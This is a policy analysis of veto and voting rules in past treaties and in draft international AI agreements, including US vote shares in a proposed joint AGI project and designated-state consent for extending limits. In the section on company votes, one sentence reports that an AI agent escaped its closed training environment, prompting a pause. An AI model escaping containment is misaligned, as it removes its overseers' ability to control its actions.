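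The draft bans the research that causes this progress, so the limits would weaken much more slowly if the ban succeeded. But Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may be impossible to stop, so the technical body keeps testing new models and can propose lower limits. Either Council member can veto these proposals. A government that wants looser rules can therefore veto each lower limit and wait for better algorithms to make the existing one less strict, without needing its rival's consent.

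Scher and colleagues point out that review conferences can strengthen treaties that are hard to amend, and give the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. However, that treaty's last three review conferences ended without an agreed document.

### A joint project in which the United States holds 52 percent

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes building advanced AI under shared control instead of banning it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but its draft treaty is precise enough to test.

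The project would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of AI chips. China could join later but not as a founder, because the author presumes the United States would not accept it as one. Member countries would need the project's approval to train a model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft.

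| Holder | Share of equity (percent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The other eight founding members together | 15 |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10 |
| Later investors, including companies | 23 |

A country is in good standing if it has neither trained models above the threshold without permission nor attacked members. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies have no votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AI, what constraints shape its values, when to deploy a model, how to enforce the rules, and any amendment to the treaty.

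The United States has more than a third of the votes, so it can block any major decision. No other state could do this alone. Even if China bought all of the 23 percent on offer and received the entire 10 percent meant for countries in good standing, it would hold 33 percent, just short of a blocking share. The nine founders together hold 67 percent, so they could pass any major decision even if every other country opposed it.

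If all the equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percent to pass a major decision, slightly more than the 12.5 percent it needed for important decisions at Intelsat in 1964. The eight other founders together have 15 percent, so they could supply this with only 0.3 percent to spare. If a founder with more than 0.3 percent refused, the United States would need votes from outside the group. It could also pass the decision without any of the other founders, since the remaining countries would hold up to 33 percent. To block the United States, the eight would need more than 18.3 percent from those countries.

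### When the United States would need no partners

This calculation changes if some of the equity has no votes. The project would sell the 23 percent in stages, and companies could buy any of it. The draft does not specify whether "two thirds" means two thirds of all equity or only of voting equity. The table assumes the second reading and assumes that countries in good standing can vote.

| Equity unsold or held by companies (percent) | Votes in existence | Votes needed for two thirds | Votes the United States needs from others |
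|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 90 | 60.0 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 53.3 | 1.3 |
| 23 | 77 | 51.3 | None |

Once 22 of the 23 percent is unsold or held by companies, the United States has two thirds of the votes and can amend the treaty alone. It could do so on the first day, before anyone had bought a share, when it would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. The draft also leaves unclear whether countries in good standing that have not joined can vote. If they cannot, the American share could be as high as 52 of 67, or about 78 percent. The drafters could prevent the United States from amending the treaty alone by measuring the two thirds against all equity, voting or not. The United States would then always need 14.7 percent from others.

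In the proposal's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which is six of the nine. However many votes it held, the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block a decision. The draft treaty text omits this second safeguard and requires only two thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight, but under the text as written the other founders could have no power over major decisions in the project's early days.

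The United States would keep its veto if the test were restored, because a decision would still need two thirds of the votes as well. Even with the support of five founding partners, the United States could not always pass a decision. If the eight founding partners held equal shares, five of them would add 9.4 percent of the votes, and the United States would need another 5.3 percent from other members when all the equity carries votes.

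The members could not enforce the treaty against the United States, because enforcement is a major decision that the United States can block. Half of the project's computing capacity would also be on American territory. The summary therefore adds physical checks, which the treaty text also leaves out. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted AI model, and unlocking the model would require six of the nine to agree.

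The list of major decisions does not include changing the 10²⁷ limit on outside training. If such a change is an ordinary decision, the United States could make it alone for every member, whereas in the MIRI draft China could veto it.

### Replacement terms by 2045

Like Intelsat's founding agreement, the Forethought draft is meant to be temporary. Members must make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If it is unclear when AGI arrived, an expert committee would decide. The draft does not specify who would appoint the committee. If the appointment is an ordinary decision, the United States could choose the committee's members alone.

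The draft also does not specify what happens if the deadline passes without a new agreement. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its majority and could refuse any replacement it disliked. If they lapsed, the members' promises not to train large models elsewhere would presumably end too. The United States would then have the strongest AI companies and half the project's computing capacity on its territory. It could probably accept either outcome more easily than its partners could, so the deadline would give them little bargaining power.

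### Government talks in December 2026

Governments are still far from negotiating terms like these. In September 2026, the United States and China held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls their first AI dialogue, while President Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails. After his summit with Xi Jinping that month, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scher and colleagues place such a channel in the second of six stages on one possible path to their agreement and beyond. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026,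 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

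Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact, planned for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the effort needs the support of both the United States and China. None of these initiatives has yet led to a published text with a voting rule. The G20 works by consensus and a bilateral agreement needs both sides, so either country can already block an outcome in these talks without a rule that names it.

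## What voting theory predicts and how the cases compare

Like the two draft AI agreements, the older treaties give only some states a veto. Economists have modeled when a group should require everyone's consent, when it should let a majority decide, and when it might give only a few members a veto.

### Two costs of a voting rule

The oldest of these approaches weighs the burden of reaching a decision, which includes the time spent negotiating and the useful proposals that fail, against the harm of losing a vote. It goes back to Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), and Posner and Sykes apply it to international organisations. A higher threshold increases the burden, because more states must agree, and reduces the harm, because fewer states can be outvoted.

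Suppose ten states vote on a proposal under which nine would gain 10 units each and the tenth would lose 30. The group would gain 60. Under unanimity, the tenth state blocks the proposal unless the others pay it at least 30. Under majority rule the proposal passes, but so does one under which six states gain 5 units each and the other four lose 10 each, which leaves the group 10 worse off. The survey *lit review of some international organisations* quotes Posner and Sykes on both problems. They add that unanimity invites hold-up.

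A designated-party consent rule falls between the two. It protects a few states from being outvoted by requiring their consent in addition to an ordinary majority. The remaining states can still be outvoted, and they also face hold-up by the veto holders. They have reason to accept this if having the powerful states in the treaty is worth more to them than the decisions those states will block.

Some evidence fits this approach. According to Forethought, Blake and Payton studied about 300 organisations and found that small organisations and those dealing with security were more likely to use unanimity. Losing a vote is most dangerous in security matters, and a small group has fewer consents to collect. Forethought also cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates in which organisations that decide by consensus scored lower on solving problems.

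Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting as a way around the trade-off. States would buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number bought, so three votes would cost nine times as much as one. A state with much at stake could then outweigh several that cared little, but it would have to pay each time. They concede that governments are unlikely to adopt anything so unusual soon.

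### Voting when nobody can enforce the result

The two-cost approach assumes that the losers of a vote will obey it. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, drop this assumption. In their model, published in final form in 2006, *N* states vote repeatedly on joint actions, such as raising a common tariff. An action works only if all of them take part. It brings each state a benefit *B* and costs it θ_L if it favours the action or θ_H if it does not, where θ_L < *B* < θ_H. Each state knows only its own cost and does not know which side it will be on in later votes.

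The action makes the group better off overall if the number of states in favour is at least

*q\** = *N* (θ_H − *B*) / (θ_H − θ_L).

In an example with ten states, the benefit is 10 and the cost is 4 for supporters and 18 for opponents. A supporter gains 6 and an opponent loses 8, so *q\** is 10 × 8/14, or 5.7. If a court could enforce the result, the best rule would be six votes out of ten.

Without a court, an outvoted state can save itself 8 by not taking part. It will comply only if it expects to lose more later, when the others stop cooperating. Let *U* be a state's average gain per decision, and let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of benefit at the next decision. The discount factor is high when governments are patient and stable and when decisions come up often. The outvoted state complies if

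θ_H − *B* ≤ δ*U* / (1 − δ).

If each state independently favours an action with probability 0.7, *U* is about 2.03 under the six-vote rule, and the condition holds only if δ is at least 0.80. Under unanimity, the condition holds however impatient the states are, because no state ever has to act against its will. But all ten states agree only 3 percent of the time, so *U* falls to 0.17. Unanimity is therefore a poor rule, but it may still be the best one available if the states are too impatient for the six-vote rule.

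Raising the threshold only part of the way from *q\** to unanimity does not help. Under a nine-vote rule, the one outvoted state still saves 8 by defecting, and the agreement is worth less to that state because fewer decisions pass. In this model, the best rule is always either *q\** or unanimity.

Maggi and Morelli also find that majority rule is easier to sustain when members tend to want the same things, even though such members would often agree unanimously. Their agreement makes the organisation more valuable, so an outvoted state has more to lose by defecting. When states are moderately patient, the best system uses unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority rule for the rest.

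### Why only some states might get a veto

In Maggi and Morelli's model, all states are alike, so either every state gets a veto or none does. They suggest in their closing remarks, but do not prove, that this changes when some states are more powerful. A powerful state loses less if cooperation breaks down, so the others cannot deter it as easily from ignoring a vote. The best rule may then give a veto only to the powerful states.

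To illustrate this with the ten-state example, suppose that a breakdown would harm one state only a quarter as much as it would harm each of the others. The table compares three rules.

| Votes needed | Average gain for an ordinary state | Lowest δ at which ordinary states comply | Lowest δ at which the powerful state complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any six | 2.03 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Six, including the powerful state | 1.42 | 0.85 | Any |
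| All ten | 0.17 | Any | Any |

If δ is between 0.85 and 0.94, then of the three rules, the second is the best one that the states will obey. However, the veto reduces an ordinary state's gain by about 30 percent, which weakens that state's reason to comply. If δ is 0.82, the ordinary states would obey a simple six-vote rule but not one with a veto, which leaves only unanimity.

*Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (Caro-Burnett 2022) develops a full model with unequal members and applies it to the United Nations. The states again have no outside enforcer, and they cannot pay each other. Caro-Burnett divides them into founders, who lose relatively more by complying with a decision they dislike, and others, who lose less. Under some conditions, the best arrangement is a council in which the founders have permanent vetoes and the others take turns voting. For some parameter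 values, the model reproduces the Security Council's actual numbers of permanent and rotating seats.

This model covers the Council's ordinary decisions, not Charter amendments. "Best" here means best for the founders, because the main version of the model counts only their welfare, although the result still holds if the other members' welfare counts a little. The model therefore explains why the founders of the UN might have chosen such a council, but gives the other members little reason to think it fair. It also assumes no payments, which is questionable because research cited by Caro-Burnett links a temporary Council seat to increased foreign aid.

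### What a vote can reveal

The models so far assume that states know what they want. But governments are often unsure whether a proposal is good, and each has information it cannot share, perhaps because it is classified. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2015) look for a rule that uses this information in the decision and still lets every member protect itself.

Ordinary unanimity does this badly. A state with mild doubts must either suppress them or block the proposal. Its vote also matters only if all the others vote yes, and their yes votes would suggest that they have seen favourable evidence, so it may discount its own. If every state reasons this way, a bad proposal can pass. In *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?*, Bouton takes this point from earlier work on juries, which found that requiring unanimity can make convicting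 an innocent defendant more likely.

The proposed remedy gives each voter three choices: yes, abstain or veto. A proposal passes if nobody vetoes it and the number of abstentions stays within a set limit. A doubtful state can therefore abstain, which counts against the proposal without vetoing it. The European Union has a similar rule for foreign policy, under which a proposal fails if more than a third of the members formally abstain. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (2018), the published version of the paper, proves that the proposed rule does at least as well for every voter as the usual forms of unanimity, and reports laboratory experiments that also favoured it.

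Every voter has a veto under this rule, so the result does not support giving one to only a few states. It does show a weakness in treaties that require ratification by named states. A permanent member of the Security Council that has doubts about a resolution can abstain and let it pass, but when a Charter amendment needs its ratification, it must either ratify the amendment or block it.

### How quickly the chances fall

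If a rule requires the consent of *n* states, and each agrees with probability 0.9 independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is 0.9ⁿ. The last column of the table shows how high each state's probability of agreeing would have to be for the proposal to have a 50% chance of passing.

| Required states | Example | Chance that all agree (percent) | Needed from each for an even chance (percent) |
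|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IMF | 90 | 50 |
| 2 | MIRI's draft AI agreement | 81 | 71 |
| 3 | 1963 test ban | 73 | 79 |
| 5 | UN Charter | 59 | 87 |
| 29 | Antarctic Treaty | 5 | 97.6 |
| 34 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 | 98.0 |
| 44 | 1996 test ban | 1 | 98.4 |

An ordinary two-thirds majority, by contrast, becomes almost certain as the group grows if each state favours a proposal with probability 0.9. It becomes harder to reach only if that probability is below two thirds. At 0.6, a body of nine reaches two thirds about 48 percent of the time and a body of 99 only about 10 percent. Dixon and Holden argue in *Amending the Constitution* (2009) that the growth of legislatures has made the United States constitution harder to amend in a similar way, although its formal thresholds have not changed.

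In practice, states' decisions to consent are correlated. Suppose each required state agrees to nine proposals in ten. If they all agreed to the same nine, the chance of success would be 90 percent however many states there were. If no two ever refused the same proposal, it would be 80 percent with two states and 50 percent with five, and could be zero with ten. Shared aims raise the chance that all the states will agree. The Antarctic mining ban needed ratification by 26 states, and all of them ratified within seven years. If each had decided independently, with a 90 percent chance of agreeing, all 26 would have agreed only 6 percent of the time. Rivals that oppose whatever the other supports lower the chance of success.

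The probability that a state consents also depends on what the others have done. In August 1965, the last permanent members to ratify the Security Council's enlargement would have taken all the blame if it had failed. Each of the nine states whose ratification the test ban treaty still needs can say that eight others have not ratified it either.

A refusal can also be temporary. If each remaining required state has a 10 percent chance of ratifying in any year, the last one ratifies after about 15 years on average when two remain, 22 years when five remain and 42 years when 44 remain. On this assumption, a long list delays entry into force rather than preventing it. But the calculation leaves out states that withdraw their ratification, as Russia did in 2023.

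### When consent has a price

If states can pay each other, a veto may change who benefits from a decision instead of stopping it. Suppose an amendment would bring the group a total gain of 100, and each veto holder demands 25 for its consent. With two veto holders, the amendment passes and they take half the gain. With five, the demands total 125, which exceeds the gain, so the amendment fails even if each would have accepted 15.

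A state that hopes for payment has reason to hide how little it would accept, so the other states may not discover this in time. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) show that a party may want a deal to pass but fear that voting yes will reveal too much about its position. In Maggi and Morelli's model, payments can make it easier to keep an outvoted state from defecting, but a state that favours an action may vote against it to collect compensation, and those who promised to pay may refuse once the action has been taken. Payments therefore widen the range of conditions in which majority rule works but cannot fully replace patience.

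Requiring everyone's consent does not guarantee fair shares either. Eraslan and Merlo (2017), in *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?*, find that unanimity can produce more unequal results than majority rule when the bargaining players can contribute different amounts.

In the six cases, when a state received something in return for its consent, it was usually a concession on another issue. The United States accepted smaller voting shares at the IMF and the World Bank in return for higher thresholds. When Congress approved the IMF's 2010 reform, it also demanded a change in the Fund's lending rules, which the Fund made the following month. But some states refuse consent without seeking anything in exchange. By August 1996, India wanted to be taken off the test ban's list, not offered something to stay on it.

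The other parties can sometimes escape hold-up by leaving a treaty and making a new one. Posner and Sykes, as Forethought quotes them, describe how the leading members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did this in the 1990s, when some governments resisted new commitments. The leading members left the agreement and founded the World Trade Organization, and the rest had to join or lose access to those members' markets on the old terms. This worked because the remaining governments needed the states that left. The non-nuclear states that wrote their own ban on nuclear weapons in 2017 had no such leverage over the nuclear powers.

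### The six cases side by side

The two test bans have separate rows because their rules differ.

| Case | How it singles out states | What they control | Default outcome | Can the group change? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Names five | Ratification of amendments | Text stays the same | Only by amendment, though governments and successor states can take over a seat | Three amendments, none reducing the five's powers |
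| 1963 test ban | Names three | Adoption and ratification of amendments | Underground tests stay legal | Only by amendment | No amendment |
| 1996 test ban | Lists 44, chosen by a criterion | Entry into force | Treaty has no binding force | No | Nine ratifications missing after 30 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five by a fixed test, plus parties on the IAEA Board | Amendments, but not the 1995 extension | Text stays the same | Yes, yearly | No amendment; indefinite extension |
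| Antarctic Treaty | Twelve founders, plus states active in research | Nearly all decisions | Permanent rules continue; temporary ones lapse | Yes, if all agree | Mining ban holds; krill measure lapsed; new applicants blocked |
| IMF | More than 15 percent of votes | Amendments and quotas | Quotas and text stay the same | Yes, but changing quotas needs 85 percent | United States keeps its veto; long delays |
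| Intelsat | Votes by estimated traffic, later by use | Nearly all decisions until 1973 | Interim terms continue | Yes, as use changed | United States gave up its majority and veto |

The number of vetoes does not predict the outcome well. The three states with a veto over amendments to the 1963 test ban treaty have allowed none, whereas the five permanent members of the Security Council have allowed three amendments to the UN Charter. At Intelsat, the United States alone could have kept the old terms indefinitely, but it agreed to replace them. The outcome that veto holders faced if they refused a change explains more. The United States and Britain preferred the existing test ban to a stricter one, so they had little to lose by refusing. By contrast, the permanent members faced growing competition for the old Council's elected seats in 1965, and by 1971 American officials expected their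 country's share of satellite traffic to shrink.

Maggi and Morelli's reasoning about powerful states fits the test ban well. If a majority had outlawed American underground tests in 1991, the United States would probably have left the treaty, and the other parties could not have stopped it, so the veto reflected a limit on what they could enforce. The same reasoning does not explain why the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a veto to whichever parties sit on the IAEA Board. Togo, for example, has a seat but could do without the treaty no more easily than its neighbours that have none.

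The prediction that states will keep strict rules for high-stakes decisions holds for the IMF, where loans need a majority and amendments need 85 percent. The 1995 extension of the main treaty against nuclear weapons needed only a simple majority, even though the treaty's survival was at stake. A majority could safely decide because the outvoted states had little temptation to defect. An indefinite extension required them only to keep doing what they already did, and defecting would have released their rivals too.

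Posner and Sykes predict that similar states and patient states will accept weaker voting rules, and they expect richer states to be more patient. Intelsat fits this prediction because its largest investors were mostly wealthy allies. The Antarctic Treaty also fits, because its members disagree about who owns the continent and have kept unanimity. Despite their wealth, the United States, Britain and France kept their vetoes where nuclear weapons or their standing in the Security Council were at stake.

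The models are least accurate about change over time. In Maggi and Morelli's model, an organisation may move from unanimity to majority rule as it grows, but never back. Gould's *What Consensus?* (2016) examined the rules of 219 international organisations and found an abrupt and widespread rise in decisions by consensus. This does not quite refute the prediction, because consensus can coexist with a majority vote held in reserve, as it does under the Montreal Protocol. But the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may also vote at review conferences, and they have let three in a row fail rather than do so.

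Several of these mismatches may arise because Maggi and Morelli's model assumes that states choose a rule without knowing which side they will be on later. The United States knew in 1963 that it wanted to keep testing, and American officials could forecast their country's share of satellite traffic years ahead. States that can foresee their own interests choose rules that protect those interests, whether or not the rules are best for the group.

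### What six cases cannot establish

These six treaties were chosen because they have a designated-party rule and a well-documented history. They cannot show that the rule caused what followed. Governments insist on vetoes when they expect serious conflict, and such conflict causes deadlock under almost any rule. The 1996 test ban, for instance, might lack the United States, China and Russia under any threshold.

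A count of vetoes also leaves out any amendments that governments never proposed because they expected one state to refuse. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans make a similar point in *Insuring the weak* about the right to leave an organisation. In their model, the strong members hold back because the weak could leave, so the right may matter a great deal even if no state uses it or threatens to. Their data on organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 show that exit clauses are more common where members vote by majority or by weight, which suggests that states without a veto want another form of protection.

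But a lack of proposals does not prove that a veto deterred them. By 1985 nobody had proposed an amendment to Intelsat's 1971 agreement, even though no single state could block one. To tell deterrence from indifference, historians need records of what officials considered and dropped, such as the State Department's 1968 papers on Intelsat. Few governments release such papers while the treaty is still in dispute.

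## Whether extending an AI agreement should need the consent of leading AI states

An AI agreement with an end date needs a rule for extending it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the governments could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Finke assumes that China and all the members of NATO have signed. If they cannot all agree, Finke suggests letting a smaller designated group approve the move to the next phase, but does not specify which states should be in it.

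### Which states would have to consent

MIRI's draft names the United States and China, while Forethought's draft weights votes by investment. A treaty could also designate any state that passes a test of computing power or AI model capability. The table compares these methods by inference from the older treaties, since neither draft compares them.

| Method | If a third state takes the lead | If a designated state falls behind | How a state could game it |
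|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the United States and China | It has no veto unless both agree to add it | It keeps its veto | Little scope |
| A minimum share of computing power | It gains a veto on reaching the minimum | It loses its veto | Buying or hiding chips |
| A test of model capability | It gains a veto if the test detects its lead | It loses its veto | Training for the test, or hiding its best models |
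| Votes weighted by computing power | It gains votes gradually | It loses votes gradually | Buying or hiding chips |

For now, it is hard to dispute naming the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Finke cites an estimate that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. A named state that fell behind would keep a veto it no longer deserved. It would seldom want to block an extension, because limits hold back the states ahead of it, but it could still demand something in return for its consent.

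A test based on computing power would not settle even whether China's consent was required. If the threshold were 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, China would barely qualify on the figure above. On another measure, the combined performance of large clusters of AI chips, Epoch AI put its share at 15 percent in May 2025. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, with a range equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 processors. If China's true share were 10 percent and inspectors found none of the smuggled chips, they would record about 7 percent, and China would have to declare chips it was not supposed to have in order to obtain a veto.

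The drafters would also have to decide whether to count chips by the owner's country or by where the chips are located. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, but some of their data centres are abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers don't own the chips they use, so a country could host a lot of computing power without having any leading developers. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find similar gaps across the industry. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland account for nine of the positions they record in the AI supply chain, but production on Swiss territory accounts for only one. For Vietnam, the figures are one by headquarters and four by production. They warn that neither measure is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

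Shares of computing power can also change quickly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that rate lasted for a five-year term, chips sold before the agreement would provide only about 1 percent of the total by the end. The list of designated states at renewal would then depend almost entirely on who had bought chips during the term. A state that wanted a veto would have a reason to buy more of them, which an agreement meant to slow AI development should not reward.

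A capability test would be closer to what governments care about, but it is harder to design. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training and is often expressed as perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 that companies base limits on it. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

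Training after the first stage can make a large difference. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that probably shared the same first stage. The one with extra training in reasoning and more time to work out each answer scored 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions, and the other scored 48 percent. The extra training probably used less than a tenth as much computing power as the first stage. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did. A state could therefore lead the field with an unremarkable perplexity score. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raises the same problem for laws that rely on the scale of pretraining.

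A capability test has a more basic problem under an agreement that bans more capable models. A state could newly qualify as a leader only by breaking the ban or by developing its models before it joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided rewarding new nuclear tests by counting only those before 1967, but a cut-off date again produces a fixed list of states.

Weighted votes would give the two leaders very different powers. If votes matched the shares of computing power above, the United States could alone pass any decision that needed a two-thirds majority, while China could block a decision only if the threshold were above 90 percent. Capping the largest share, as Intelsat did, would not solve the problem. Suppose ten members held all the computing power, each member's votes were capped at 40 percent of the total, and the other nine split the United States' excess equally. China would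 have 13.6 percent, too little to block a decision that needed 85 percent. The drafters could adjust the formula until both states had a veto, but that would in effect be the same as naming the two states in the treaty.

Other states could claim a say because the leaders depend on them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. States that supply the leaders already have some leverage without a veto, because they can threaten to stop. If an AI agreement is to have designated parties, the simplest method is probably to name the United States and China for one term and require a new decision on the list at each renewal. The parties would at least have to reconsider the list, although the two states could use their power to block the renewal to insist on staying on it.

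### Whether companies should have a vote

The companies that build the most capable AI know more about it than most governments do, and some of their leaders now favour restraint. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both think development needs to slow down. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards for the industry. OpenAI also reports that it paused work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had escaped its closed training environment (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

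Some international organizations have given private bodies a formal role. Representatives of employers and workers hold half the seats on the ILO's Governing Body, although only states ratify amendments to the ILO's constitution. At Intelsat, the company COMSAT cast the American votes, although its interests were narrower than the US government's.

Forethought's draft lets companies buy shares in the joint project but gives them no votes, to make the project more legitimate and more acceptable to governments. The case for denying companies votes is stronger when an agreement restricts them. Finke expects businesses with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not doing so makes AI safer. Company votes could also count the same interests twice, since a government under pressure from its industry might already be voting as the companies wished.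 Because most of the largest companies are American, other governments would see company votes as extra votes for the United States.

The companies could contribute more usefully by supplying evidence. Kaplan notes that they rarely share the kind of data he and OpenAI published. An agreement could require them to give such data to inspectors. It could also let them comment before governments vote, without requiring their consent to any decision.

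### The case for requiring the leaders' consent

If a leading AI state rejects an agreement's limits, they bind only the states that matter less. Scher and colleagues give this reason for building their agreement around the United States and China, whose strategic interests they think it must accommodate. The same reasoning applies to an extension. On Epoch AI's figures, an extension without the United States would cover at most 28 percent of the world's AI computing power. An extension without China could cover about 90 percent, but that figure is misleading because Chinese developers could close a seven-month gap and pull ahead while the limits stopped American companies from advancing. The United States would then be unlikely to stay in the extension for long.

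Outvoting a leading AI state could also be worse than letting the agreement lapse, because that state might remain a party and secretly break the limits while its rivals kept to them. If the agreement lapsed, every state would know that the limits had ended. Maggi and Morelli assume that no outside authority can make states obey a vote. The same would be true of an AI agreement unless its inspectors could detect a hidden training run and the other members were willing to act on what the inspectors found.

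The other argument is that the leading states may not join without this power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. A government may refuse to give up its lead unless it can decide later whether to keep doing so. Forethought's proposal gives the United States a majority of the votes for a similar reason. Its author thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is one that the United States dominates anyway.

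However, both leaders might have other reasons to join. Forethought lists several for the United States, including shared costs, access to foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. It also suggests that the Netherlands and other suppliers could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. A right to leave may reassure a government almost as well as a veto. In the model of Daßler and colleagues, states that expect to be outvoted demand a right to exit before they join. The countries of Central and Eastern Europe obtained such a right while negotiating to join the European Union, which by then had abolished many national vetoes.

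The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty without a veto over its extension, so leading states will sometimes join a treaty on those terms. But that treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons and mainly restricted other states. An AI agreement of the kind MIRI proposes would restrict the leading AI states most, so they would have more to fear from being outvoted on how long it lasted.

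### The case against

If extending the agreement requires a leading state's consent, that state can end the limits when it suits it best. At each renewal, states can compare the agreement with an open race, which looks most attractive to the state furthest ahead. A known end date also lets developers prepare for a lapse. Finke warns that developers who expect one could spend the agreement's last months getting ready to expand, and that the parties might have to tighten the limits to prevent this. A leading state with a veto would know better than anyone else whether the agreement would lapse, because it would be making that decision itself.

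The risk that a leading state will refuse consent accumulates with each renewal. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades. If two leading states each independently consent to nine extensions in ten, the chance that both agree to the first renewal is 81 percent. An agreement with five-year terms needs four renewals to last 25 years, and the chance that both agree to all four is 43 percent. A shared fear of AI would improve these odds, while rivalry between the two states could worsen them.

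The leader can also bargain at each renewal. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was due to expire in February 2021 and could be extended only if both governments consented. In 2020 Russia offered to extend it without conditions, but the United States asked for concessions first, including a freeze on all Russian warheads. The two sides extended the treaty for five years two days before the deadline, and only after a new American president had dropped the demands. An AI agreement would be open to the same tactic. Private interests would also use the expiry date to put pressure on governments, since, as Finke observes, the end of a fixed term gives outside groups an obvious time to do so.

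A government whose consent is needed to extend an agreement can also let it expire without giving a reason. By contrast, most arms control treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, require a state that withdraws to cite "extraordinary events". Governments can usually meet this requirement, but it makes them state a case that others can dispute. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, for example, President George W. Bush cited possible attacks by terrorists and hostile states, as Finke recounts.

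### Whether a leader could withdraw anyway

Supporters of requiring consent can reply that the requirement changes very little, because a leading state that dislikes the agreement can leave it. This is partly right. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal after four months' notice, and the leading state's main rival would probably then withdraw too.

A lapse still differs legally from a withdrawal, because a lapse frees every party at once, while after a withdrawal each remaining party has to decide openly whether to leave too. The drafters would need to ensure that the agreement stays in force for the remaining parties, because some withdrawal clauses let one state end a treaty for everyone. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, one state could do this by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the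 limits on all five navies ended two years later.

How much the difference matters depends on how much a leader would lose by withdrawing. Let *s* be what the leader expects to gain by escaping the limits and *w* what it would lose by leaving publicly, through the blame, the wait and any duties during the notice period. If extension requires its consent, the leader ends the agreement whenever *s* is greater than zero. If the others can extend without its consent, it leaves only when *s* is greater than *w*. For example, if *w* is 15, a leader that would gain 10 would end the agreement under the first rule but stay under the second, while a leader that would gain 20 would escape the limits under either rule.

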